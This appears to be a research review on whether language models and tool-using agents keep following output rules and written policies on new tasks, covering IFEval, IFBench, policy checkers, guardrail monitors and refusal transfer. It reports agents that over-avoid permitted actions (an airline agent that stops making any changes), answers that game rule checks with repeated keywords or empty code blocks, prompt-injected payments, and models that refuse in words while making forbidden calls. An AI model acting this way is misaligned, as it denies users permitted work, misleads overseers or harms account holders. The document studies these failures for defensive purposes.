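Suppose a model has practised "use at most N sentences" on summaries, with N always between 20 and 40. Its developers could test it in four ways:

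| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The request | At most 30 sentences, in a cover letter |
| The value | At most 5 sentences, in a summary |
| The combination | At most 30 sentences and no commas, after practising the two rules separately |
| The rule | Two statements for every question |

A new request or a new combination doesn't change the rule. A new value changes the rule's limit but not what the limit applies to, so the resulting rule is between an old one and a new one.

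Most of this research builds on IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of 541 prompts. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with up to three rules drawn from 25 templates.

### Known rules on new requests

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They took requests from a public training collection and added rules from IFEval's 25 templates and from 29 templates of their own. Training raised the model's IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2%.

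The model had practised IFEval's rules on other requests, so this is good evidence that a model can keep following an output rule when the request changes. However, the training requests were already very varied, which made this an easier test than asking an agent to fetch a key when it has only fetched balls.

In a series of runs, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on their own 29 rule templates plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. The model scored highest on IFEval when its training included all 25, but the number included made much less difference to its score on unfamiliar rules.

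They also changed when the rule arrived. In the usual form, the user states the request and the rule together. In the other form, the model already has an answer in front of it and the user asks for a rewrite that follows the rule. These are the scores on IFEval's rules for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model:

| Form used in training | Tested with rule and request together | Tested with a rewrite |
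|---|---|---|
| Rule and request together | 89.1% | 85.2% |
| Rewrite | 81.5% | 90.2% |
| Both | 86.6% | 89.5% |

When the model was trained only on the other form, it scored 5 points lower on rewrites and nearly 8 points lower on ordinary requests than when it was trained on the form being tested. It scored 74.7% on ordinary requests before any of this training, so training only on rewrites still produced almost half the improvement that training on ordinary requests did. Training on both forms closed most of the gap.

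Results are similar when the conversation changes more. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Tülu 3 to follow rules in single English messages. On a test with several turns and several languages, its third-turn score rose from 40.3% to 54.0%. Its score for following rules in a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, rose from 33.2% to 54.7%. Those tests changed some of the rules as well as the setting, so the gains don't isolate how well rule-following transfers when only the setting changes.

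None of these experiments tests one rule on increasingly difficult requests. How hard a rule is to follow can depend heavily on the request. A ban on using any word twice, for example, is easy to follow in a five-word slogan but very hard in a recipe.

### Known rules with new values

Most of the templates contain a number that testers can change. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the same range as the test, so practising a rule at some values evidently did not teach it to apply the rule equally well at others. A third model, trained on a wider range that included the test values, did about as well as the second and often better.

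Very small changes to a rule's wording can also make a model fail. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the word limit in 48 IFEval prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of 10, using three versions of the rule ("at least", "at most" and "around"), for a total of 10,944 prompts. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many prompts that it had passed. Any answer that satisfied the old limit would also satisfy the new one, so these failures can't be due to a harder rule.

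### Several rules at once

In an early experiment, *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) trained a model to follow a keyword rule on only one kind of task, writing headlines. Each headline had to contain a given keyword at the beginning, at the end or anywhere. The model also learned seven other tasks, such as writing haiku, and the researchers report that it could combine instructions in ways it had never practised. The rule was easy to follow because they took each keyword from the article's real headline, so a good headline would often have contained it anyway.

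Practising rules one at a time may not prepare a model to follow several together. In *From Complex to Simple*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared training on prompts that mostly had one rule with training on prompts that mostly had three to five. Before this training, Vicuna-7B, a small model of the time, completely followed 45% of two-rule prompts. That share fell to 40% after the single-rule training and rose to 56% after the multi-rule training. The multi-rule training also raised the share for three-rule prompts from 37% to 47%, but lowered it for four-rule prompts from 31% to 22%.

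Pyatkin and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning. Training with up to five or six rules per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have no more than three. A six-rule prompt gives the model practice at tracking more requirements than any test prompt contains.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) has the most detailed measurements of what happens as rules accumulate. Vasileva gave 15 models short writing requests with 1 to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types, and excluded sets of rules that no text could satisfy. Programs did all the checking. The rules in the longer prompts were no harder individually than those in the shorter ones.

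On average, the models followed 72% of rules when there was only one. Each additional rule reduced the average to about 92% of its previous level:

share of rules followed = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1), where k is the number of rules.

With eight rules, the models still followed about 41% of them, but they followed all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. Most of this gap arises because the chance of following every rule shrinks with each added rule. If a model follows each rule 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows two rules 81% of the time (0.9²) and eight rules 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

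The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows five of the 15, with results for all prompt lengths together:

| Model | Individual rules followed | Prompts with every rule followed | Rules at which fewer than half of prompts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.4% | 17.3% | 2 |
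| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |

Vasileva argues that rules fail together mainly because failures accumulate, and that particular pairs of rules rarely interfere with each other. The correlations between failures support this. They averaged only 0.067, and the highest were between rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences also breaks a rule about what their first letters must spell.

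Adding rules still affected how well the models followed the existing ones, even though the failures were independent. Otherwise, the models would have followed 72% of rules in prompts of every length. They wrote the correct number of sentences every time when that was the only rule, but only 54% of the time across all prompts. Compliance with a ban on a particular word fell much less, from 98% to 90%. Vasileva found that the largest drops were generally for rules a model has to keep track of throughout the text. For these rules, how often a model follows one on its own is a poor guide to how often it will follow it alongside others, even unrelated ones.

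Some of the failures had little to do with the rules. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on satisfiable prompts were refusals to answer. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because its reasoning had been using up the space for its answer. Where a model drops below 50% therefore depends partly on the test conditions.

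The programs also passed some answers that met the wording of a rule but not its purpose. One rule required blocks of code, and 82.4% of the answers that passed contained empty blocks.

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on a few models. Asking a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Asking it to check and revise its answer, or allowing five attempts and counting any success, let models follow one or two more rules at best. Allowing five attempts helped only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent, because the models tended to fail the same prompts each time.

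In another experiment, the models were given contradictory rules, such as a ban on the letter "e" and a requirement to include the word "telephone". In conflicts of this kind, they included the required word in 73% of cases and never obeyed the letter ban. Their choices between types of rule were consistent across all 15 models.

### Rules the model has never practised

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test models on 58 unfamiliar rules, none of which appear in IFEval. The rules cover skills such as counting, formatting and copying parts of the prompt. For example, one requires two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be French. Each of the 300 prompts adds one or two rules to a request from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The requests came from an unreleased part of WildChat, so models could not have trained on them. People also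 checked that each rule was compatible with its request.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's small set of rules. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but they also chose IFBench's rules to be challenging, so the gap reflects the rules' difficulty as well as their unfamiliarity.

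Pyatkin and colleagues trained a Tülu 3 model that improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, whose rules it had never practised. Some of what it learned therefore applied beyond the individual rules in its training. Its score rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on rules about words, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting rules. The new rules were still somewhat related to the training rules, which the researchers had designed to teach skills that models lacked, including counting and copying.

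The training method affected known rules much more than new ones. In a comparison on the same prompts, a version of Tülu 3 scored 89.7% on the known rules in IFEval after reinforcement learning and 79.7% after direct preference optimization. On the new rules in IFBench, the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%.

Another experiment left one category of IFEval's rules out of training at a time, then tested the model on the whole benchmark. Leaving out rules about length or keywords lowered the score most, while leaving out rules about capital letters or format hardly affected it. This suggests that only some kinds of rule need direct practice. But the experiment measured the overall score, which also depends on how often each category appears in the test.

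Peng and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they trained models on five types of rule (length, keywords, format, content and style) and measured each type in IFEval separately. The models improved on most types, including some they were not trained on, but improved more on the trained types.

The IFBench scores from 2025 are out of date. In Artificial Analysis' independent test runs, *IFBench Benchmark*, Grok 4.3 scores highest at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. Current models are much better at these 58 rules, but they may not be better at unfamiliar rules in general. Pyatkin and colleagues published the rules and the programs that check them, so later developers could have trained their models on them. IFBench would then test those models on known rules with new requests.

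### When obeying the rule spoils the answer

Training a model to follow output rules can make it worse at carrying out the request itself. After Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 this way, its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points.

They also asked GPT-4.1 to rate answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts without showing it the rules. It preferred the answers the model wrote before the training. In an extreme case, the question was how much a flower shop should lower its prices to maximize profit, and the rules required at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The answer only repeated the keywords in bold and did not attempt the calculation.

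Unlike the agent that crosses lava to save steps, this model followed the rule but missed the goal, because its reward depended only on the rule. A test that counted only violations would give the flower shop answer a perfect score.

Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy was to add a second reward from a model trained on human preferences. Let V be the points an answer earns for following rules and S be the preference model's rating. The combined reward is:

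- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less, whatever the rating

With one rule worth 1 point, a good answer that follows it earns 2, a poor answer that follows it earns 0.5, and an answer that breaks it earns 0, so the model can't increase its reward by breaking the rule to write a better answer. But with two such rules, quality can outweigh a rule, as it can with any fixed penalty. A good answer that follows only one of them earns 1 + 1 = 2, while a poor answer that follows both earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

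| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on the rules alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on the rules and preferences | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward restored most of the lost quality but preserved less than half of the improvement on known rules and only about a quarter on new ones. The two training runs also differed in other ways, such as the number of attempts per prompt, so the preference reward may not account for the whole difference.

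Peng and colleagues did not find the same trade-off. AlpacaEval scores rose from 7.9 to 22.0 for their Tülu 3 model and fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5, for a second model. One likely reason is their choice of rules. They wrote rules that existing answers already satisfied, so a good answer to the request could always follow them. More than three-quarters of the rules also concerned matters such as style and content, and the language model that judged these would probably reject a string of keywords.

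The two Tülu 3 models also started from different points. Peng and colleagues' model had not yet been through preference training and had much more room to improve. The two models finished with similar scores (22.0 and 21.3), but the two teams measured them differently, so this comparison is rough.

### Rewording the prompt

HazardWorld used held-out rule texts to test whether small networks could follow new wordings. Dong and colleagues made a similar test for language models, called IFEval++. They wrote nine variants, or "cousin prompts", of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three variants reword the whole prompt, including the rule. For example, "with at least 400 words" might become "the post should be at least 400 words long". Three add another compatible rule, which isn't scored. The last three change the rule's value or, if it has none, attach the rule to a different request.

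A model gets credit for a case only if it passes every prompt in the group. Each column after the first shows the percentage of cases in which the model passed the original and all of the variants named:

| Model | Original only | With three rewordings | With three added rules | With three new values or requests | With all nine variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
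| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 passed the original prompt but failed at least one of its three rewordings in 5.5% of cases, compared with 13.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For all four models, rewording hurt performance less than adding a rule or changing the value or request. Dong and colleagues grouped new requests with changed values. Separate results for new requests would be more informative, because those keep the rule fixed.

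The scores could fall even if the new wordings were no harder to follow, because a model that has to pass four prompts has four chances to fail. If GPT-5 passed 95.9% of prompts in any wording and its failures were independent, it would pass all four only 84.6% of the time (0.959⁴) and all ten 65.8% of the time. It beat both figures, so its failures were concentrated in certain cases. The results are compatible with GPT-5 following reworded rules as often, on average, as the originals. They do show that passing a prompt once is weak evidence that a model will pass a similar one.

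Training on similar variants made a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, more consistent, while training on general instructions made it slightly less consistent. He et al. had already added some variety to their training data by describing each type of rule in eight ways, but they did not measure how much this contributed.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From History to State*, tested how rewording instructions affects agents that act over many steps. They trained modules for Qwen3-8B on recurring jobs in two simulated settings: WebShop, where the agent buys a product that matches a description, and ALFWorld, where it does household tasks through text commands. They then had GPT-5.4 reword the instructions but keep details such as sizes and prices. With the modules, the success rate fell from 76.8% to 72.2% in WebShop and from 89.6% to 89.1% in ALFWorld. Without them, the model succeeded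 in 22.5% of WebShop jobs with either wording, so the training seems to have introduced the sensitivity to wording.

Xie and colleagues also selected 446 WebShop jobs whose requirements had all appeared in the first stage of training, but never in that combination. The agent succeeded in 75.8% of them, compared with 76.8% of the original 500. Because the 446 jobs were a subset of those 500, the small difference doesn't measure the effect of a new combination.

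Both tests measure task success rather than rule-following. An agent that buys the wrong size and one that buys nothing both count as failures, and the requirements are part of the goal because they describe what to buy. The rewording was also incomplete, because a separate program that tracked the agent's progress, including which options it still had to select, kept using the original instruction. The agent could get some of the requirements from that program's summary even if it misunderstood the new wording, so the rewording test may underestimate how much wording matters.

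## Do tool-using agents keep a written policy on new jobs?

Breaking a sentence limit rarely helps a model write a better summary. But for an agent with tools, a forbidden action may be the quickest way to finish the job, or what an attacker wants. For example, a banking assistant allowed to pay only recipients the account holder named could open a file containing instructions to pay someone else.

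Policy-Verified Self-Training, a method Yu published in October 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on whether agents keep following a written policy on new jobs. Agents trained with it broke their policies much less often on new jobs, including jobs from a suite that Yu left out of training. But part of the improvement came from agents that had stopped using the restricted tools.

### Turning a checker's verdicts into training examples

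Yu used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday jobs while facing prompt injection, which is text planted in its emails, files and web pages to redirect it. AgentDojo has no policies of its own, so Yu wrote a one-page policy for each of three suites of jobs: banking, travel and workspace (email, calendar and files). A language model and some automatic checks then converted each policy into rules that a policy checker can apply to every tool call.

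The checker tracks where each piece of text came from. A recipient counts as named if the account holder typed the name, but not if it appeared only in a file, so planted text cannot authorize a payment by itself. Payments to anyone already in the account's history also pass.

Developers normally use such a checker only to block forbidden calls. Yu also used its results to choose training examples from 2,351 runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Yu fine-tuned the model on 158 clean, successful runs, then applied preference optimization with 113 pairs of runs. Each pair contained a clean run and a violating run of the same job, with the violating run cut off just after the first forbidden call.

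Suppose the account holder asks for a summary of last month's spending, and one transaction's description contains an instruction to send money to a stranger. In the preferred run, the agent writes the summary and ignores the instruction, while in the rejected run it pays the stranger. The checker and the benchmark's test of success labeled both runs, so no person had to.

### New jobs and a suite left out of training

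Yu held out 30% of the jobs in each suite. On these jobs, with planted instructions present and no checker to block anything, the share of runs with at least one forbidden call fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. Successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5% of runs, and the share of jobs the agent finished rose from 35.5% to 39.9%.

Most of the gain depended on which runs the model learned to reject. Yu trained several versions from the same preferred runs and changed only the rejected ones:

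| Rejected runs in training | Share that broke the policy | Violating runs on held-out jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | – | 28.8% |
| Failed runs without a violation | 0% | 31.9% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% |
| Any failed runs | 55% | 20.2% |
| Runs the checker rejected | 100% | 10.3% |

Preference training on failures unrelated to the policy taught the agent nothing about the policy. Successful attacks were worse training examples than the runs the checker picked, because nearly half of the attacks broke no rule that the checker enforces. Where the violating run ends may also matter. When Yu cut the rejected runs at a random point, 16.9% of test runs contained a violation, compared with 9.2% for the matching version that cut them at the forbidden call. Each version was trained only once, so the difference could be noise.

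A harder test left the whole workspace suite out of training. After training only on banking and travel, an agent violated the policy in 16.7% of workspace runs, down from 34.8%. An agent that also trained on workspace reached 14.1%, so the first agent got most of the benefit without any workspace training. The share of workspace jobs the first agent finished also rose, from 34.8% to 42.9%.

Yu reads this as the transfer of a disposition not to act on a target the user did not name. The results for individual tools support a narrower reading. Two of the restricted workspace tools also appear in the travel suite, and the improvement is concentrated there:

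| Workspace tool | Also in training? | Runs with a violation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a calendar event | yes | 22.6% | 8.3% |
| Send an email | yes | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Delete an email | no | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Delete a file | no | 3.9% | 8.3% |

Even the email result is ambiguous. The untrained agent made no permitted email calls on the held-out workspace jobs, so an agent that had stopped using email would score as well as one that checked each recipient.

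The evidence has other limits. Both models Yu trained are small and from the same family, and the result on the left-out suite comes from a single training run. The held-out jobs contained the same planted instructions as the training jobs, though the improvement held when the attacker phrased them differently (37.7% to 11.0%). Yu wrote the travel and workspace policies knowing what the attacks were, and their rules overlap. The checker that labelled the training runs also scored the tests, so any mistake in its rules affects both.

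### Why a restricted tool needs permitted uses in training

In the spending example, the preferred run contains no payment and the rejected run contains one, so the pair fits "never pay anyone" as well as the real policy. Yu's main lesson is that a restricted action has to appear in both permitted and forbidden contexts, or the agent may learn to avoid the action entirely. Yu calls this requirement a coverage condition and tested it by counting the permitted uses of each tool in the agent's safe runs.

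The payment tool had none. After training, forbidden payments on held-out banking jobs fell from 91.1 per 100 runs to zero, but permitted payments also fell, from 24.4 to 2.2. The agent had not become less likely to use tools in general, since its use of unrestricted tools hardly changed. It created new files 8.0 times per 100 runs, compared with 8.4 before.

The damage was somewhat smaller than the fall in permitted payments suggests, because the checker also permits attacker-requested payments to known payees. The success rate on banking jobs that required changing the account stayed at 25%.

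Two of the held-out travel jobs required the agent to create a calendar event. The untrained agent succeeded in 64.3% of its runs on those jobs, while the trained agent never succeeded because it had stopped creating events. Yet the safe runs contained 25 permitted uses of the calendar tool, so having both kinds of example is not enough by itself. When Yu rebuilt the pairs to limit how often each tool appeared as a bad example, the agent finished more jobs overall but still failed every travel job that required an event.

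For a closer look, Yu took 41 points from training runs at which the agent could call a restricted tool with either a permitted or a forbidden target, and recorded its next move. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

| Agent | Permitted call | Forbidden call | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 8 | 23 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 10 | 0 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 6 | 8 | 27 |
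| Qwen3-4B, after | 10 | 0 | 31 |

Neither trained agent made a forbidden call, and both made slightly more permitted calls than before, so they had learned more than to avoid using tools. But in almost all of the 23 cases where the larger model had made a forbidden call before training, it now made no call instead of one with the right target. Its ten permitted calls were all payments or emails, and it never reserved a hotel or created a calendar event, even where the policy allowed it. The smaller model's result is cleaner because none of the 41 situations had appeared in its rejected runs, while 13 had appeared in the larger model's.

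Some permitted examples were missing because the checker wrongly refused them. In one training job, the account holder asks the agent to pay a bill that has the account number printed on it. The checker refused these payments because the number came from a file. They were the only successful payments in training, so no good examples of paying someone were left. In a travel job, the checker refused a calendar event the user had requested with the words "add an event", because "add" was not on its list of words that signal a request. Yu recommends running the untrained agent's successful runs through the checker before training, to see whether it refuses anything the user asked for.

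### The airline agent that stopped making changes

Yu found the most extreme case of avoidance in τ²-bench, an airline benchmark where an agent talks to a simulated customer and must follow rules such as canceling a reservation only after the customer confirms. The untrained agent made 3.2 changes to the booking database per conversation, and 88.5% of them broke the policy. Training it to imitate clean, successful runs, most of them by a larger model, cut the number of changes to 0.78 per conversation and the share that broke the policy to 46.8%, and raised the success rate from 21.7% to 40.0%.

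Yu then added preference training on the verdicts of a policy checker. The resulting agent made no changes to the database in 60 conversations, so it committed no violations. It still passed 31.7% of the tests, more than the untrained agent. The benchmark scores each test by comparing the final database with the correct one, so an agent that does nothing passes whenever the correct outcome is no change.

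In the rejected runs, the agent had mostly made changes that the jobs required but without meeting the policy's conditions, such as cancelling before the customer agreed. The preference signal covered the whole run, so the agent learned to avoid these changes instead of asking for confirmation first. Imitation worked better here because it showed the agent complete jobs that included permitted changes.

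### New procedures and renamed tools

Other policies tell an agent which steps to take and in what order. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write such procedures in an extended form of linear temporal logic and score each run by the weight of the rules it satisfied:

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules ÷ weight of all rules).

In one problem, a tool returns a list of numbers, and the agent must send the even numbers to a second tool and the odd numbers to a third. A fourth tool then combines the results. The rules have a total weight of 46.5, so an agent that broke rules with a combined weight of 9.3 would score 1 − 9.3/46.5 = 0.8. In training, this partial credit gives a model that gets most of a procedure right more reward than one that gets it all wrong.

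Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on 300 problems. Half of the reward was for compliance, and the rest was for the correctness of the answer and how closely the run matched a reference solution.

| Test | Compliance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Practised patterns with new values | 0.56 → 0.85 | 4.8% → 67.5% |
| Practised patterns, some with an extra step | 0.62 → 0.77 | 12.0% → 46.0% |
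| Practised patterns with renamed tools | 0.65 → 0.77 | 23.1% → 61.5% |
| Patterns left out of training | 0.63 → 0.80 | 7.7% → 46.2% |

The model clearly learned more than the names of its tools and the sequences it had practised. It transferred a skill at following a stated procedure, which is different from obeying one prohibition. Each new pattern comes with its own rules, so these tests change the rules as well as the job. The rules also mostly describe how to do the job correctly. The tools do simple arithmetic, and the last two tests had only 39 problems each. One pattern in the full benchmark, with loops inside loops and branches, stayed at 0% correct after training.

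A familiar tool name can also lead an agent to break a written instruction. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use 12 lookup tools to answer questions about places, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning. In one test, they kept a familiar tool's name but rewrote its description to forbid the old use. For instance, a tool that used to return ticket prices was now only for service fees, and a new tool returned ticket prices.

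Before training, the model made the forbidden call at an average rate of 3.7% across three such tools. The rate was 17.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.8% after reinforcement learning. Imitating runs in which the old tool was always right had given the model a habit of calling it, which sometimes overrode the description. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on these questions still fell from about 91% to between 64% and 74%. The agent gained nothing by calling the old tool, so this is a failure to notice the rule more than a decision to break it to reach the goal.

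Lv and colleagues propose a remedy similar to Yu's lesson about coverage. They replaced 30% of the training runs with altered ones, in which tools had different names, returned unexpected results or failed permanently. On the ticket-price test, the supervised agent's accuracy had been half its normal level, but with the altered runs it fell only 4% below normal. The original training data contained no jobs that the agent should decline, and the agent declined only 0.2% of the time after a fatal tool error. Training with the altered runs raised that rate to 99.6%.

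### Spotting a violation in an unfamiliar setting

A separate model can monitor the agent instead. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guardrail model to read a policy and a record of an agent's actions on a website, then decide whether the agent broke the policy. A typical policy forbids submitting a form before filling in the mandatory fields.

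Their data came from five kinds of site: a forum, a map, a code repository, a shop and the shop's administration pages. They trained the guardrail on four and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each site in turn. Accuracy averaged 93.3% on the familiar sites and 90.8% on the unfamiliar one, and was at least 90% on every site. When people rechecked a sample of the labels, they agreed with 89.8% of them, so a higher score may mean little. The same language model drafted the policies for every site, which probably made the unfamiliar sites easier.

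*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports a similar result for a guard that checks individual tool calls. With the guard in place, 8.2% of attacks succeeded in familiar domains and 7.9% in unfamiliar ones. In HazardWorld, too, recognizing violations carried over to new conditions more readily than avoiding them did.

Recognizing violations helps only if the agent can then find a permitted way to do the job. Wen and colleagues tested this by letting the guardrail block proposed actions and make the agent try again. The guardrail stopped 72% of the violating proposals, but the share of jobs the agent finished without breaking the policy rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%. The guardrail let the rest of the violating proposals through, which is consistent with its results on recorded runs, where 90% of its mistakes were missed violations.

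A guard can also be too strict on unfamiliar jobs. *ActGov* (2026) uses a language model to write restrictions that a program enforces while the agent works. Under restrictions developed on one benchmark, AgentDojo, no attack succeeded on another, AgentDyn. But the restrictions also forbade most of what the new jobs required, so even without any attack, the agent finished only 10% of them, compared with 60% under restrictions developed for AgentDyn and 76.7% with no restrictions.

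Yu suggests using both training and a checker. The checker intervened in 39.2% of the untrained agent's runs and 8.8% of the trained agent's. But training did not reduce the number of jobs left unfinished because of the checker, which lowered the share of jobs finished by 4.0 percentage points for the trained agent and 3.3 points for the untrained one.

### How much skill carries over to a new environment

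An agent also needs to be able to do the new job, and reinforcement learning in one environment often adds little to an agent's skill in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, they used a question-answering task with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft) and a grid world (BabyAI). The changes are in percentage points:

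| Trained on | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in other environments. Its gains carried over much better to new jobs in the same environment. Training only on WebShop's easy jobs raised success on its hard jobs from 17.4% to 77.5%.

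The averages for other environments hide large gains and losses. Practice with a search engine raised success in WebShop from 28.6% to 47.1%, apparently because the agent had learned to write better queries. Practice in BabyAI instead lowered it to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on this list, which WebShop does not provide. A skill can therefore depend on a feature of its training environment, much as obedience can depend on a goal.

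Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, using WebShop, ALFWorld, a box-pushing puzzle and a simulated science laboratory. In 16 of 18 comparisons, training in one environment lowered success in another. For example, training in ALFWorld cut success in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%. Some of these losses reflect forgetting more than failed transfer, because the starting models had already practiced a little in some of the test environments.

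Liu and colleagues reduced the losses by adding irrelevant details, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, to what the agent observed in half of its training runs. With this change, the agent trained in WebShop succeeded in 17.8% of ALFWorld jobs, up from 10.8% without it but still below the 25.8% it managed before any training. Letting the model reason step by step also helped preserve its skill in other environments. Xi and colleagues had success training agents in several environments in turn. An agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5% in TextCraft and kept its WebShop score within 0.2 points.

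None of these environments has a written policy, so the results concern only skill. They still matter for interpreting violation rates on unfamiliar jobs, because an agent that no longer reaches the checkout will rarely break a rule about what it may buy, and so will look more obedient than it is. This does not explain the result for Yu's left-out suite, where the agent finished more jobs after training and broke the policy in fewer runs. It could explain a similar drop in violations for an agent whose success rate had fallen sharply.

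## Does a model that refuses in conversation also refuse when it can act?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests that would help someone cause harm. Like the rule about lava, this rule applies whatever the user's goal is. In 2026, several teams gave models tools or a robot arm instead of only a chat window, and kept the harmful requests much the same. Every model they compared in both settings carried out some requests of a kind it had refused in conversation.

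### Counting only what the model refused in chat

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts are grouped in matched triples, each with an ordinary chat message, a version with tools, and a version with tools and a more pressing or manipulative message. Half of the triples contain a harmful request and half a harmless one. Each field has five tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. A program checks every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as skipping a required approval.

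The obvious way to measure transfer is to compare how often a model holds back in chat and with tools. But two equal rates can hide a complete change in which requests the model acts on. Suppose a model receives ten harmful requests in both settings:

| | Forbidden call with tools | No forbidden call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused in chat** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Answered in chat** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
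| **Total** | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The model held back on six of the ten requests in each setting, so the difference is zero. Yet half of its refusals did not carry over. Gupta and colleagues' measure, conditioned divergence, picks this up by counting only the requests that the model refused in chat:

conditioned divergence = refused requests that led to a forbidden call ÷ all refused requests = 3/6 = 50%.

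If the model had made all four forbidden calls on the four requests it answered in chat, the difference would still be zero, but the conditioned divergence would be 0/6 = 0%. The plain difference also depends on how often the model refuses in chat. If a model refuses 20% of requests in chat, its refusal rate can fall by at most 20 points, even if none of its refusals carry over.

These are the results for the second prompt in each triple, which provides tools but adds no pressure. The last column follows from the overall rate of forbidden calls.

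| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden calls on refused requests | Forbidden calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make a forbidden call if it had refused the request in chat, so refusal carried over to some extent. But Qwen's refusals in chat were a very poor guide to what it would do with tools. Command-R's figure is low partly because it tended to avoid using tools. It called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. It also used tools on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

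Adding pressure raised conditioned divergence to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, but made little or no difference for the other three models. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered divergence for every model. Gemma's fell from 25% with neutral instructions to 3% with the reminders, while Qwen's was still 39% with the reminders.

The benchmark has two weaknesses. The prompts with tools also mention those tools, so the wording changes along with the setting. A model's chat refusals are also not perfectly consistent, so some of the divergence might appear even between two chat versions of the same request. Comparing two chat versions would give the measure a baseline.

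### Refusing in words while making the call

A model can also refuse and act in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, scored the tool calls and the final message separately in 17,420 runs, most of them attempts to obtain restricted information. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs but had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in 7% of the runs where it refused. When the instructions told the models to check that an action was authorized, the six models still made a forbidden call and then refused in 219 runs.

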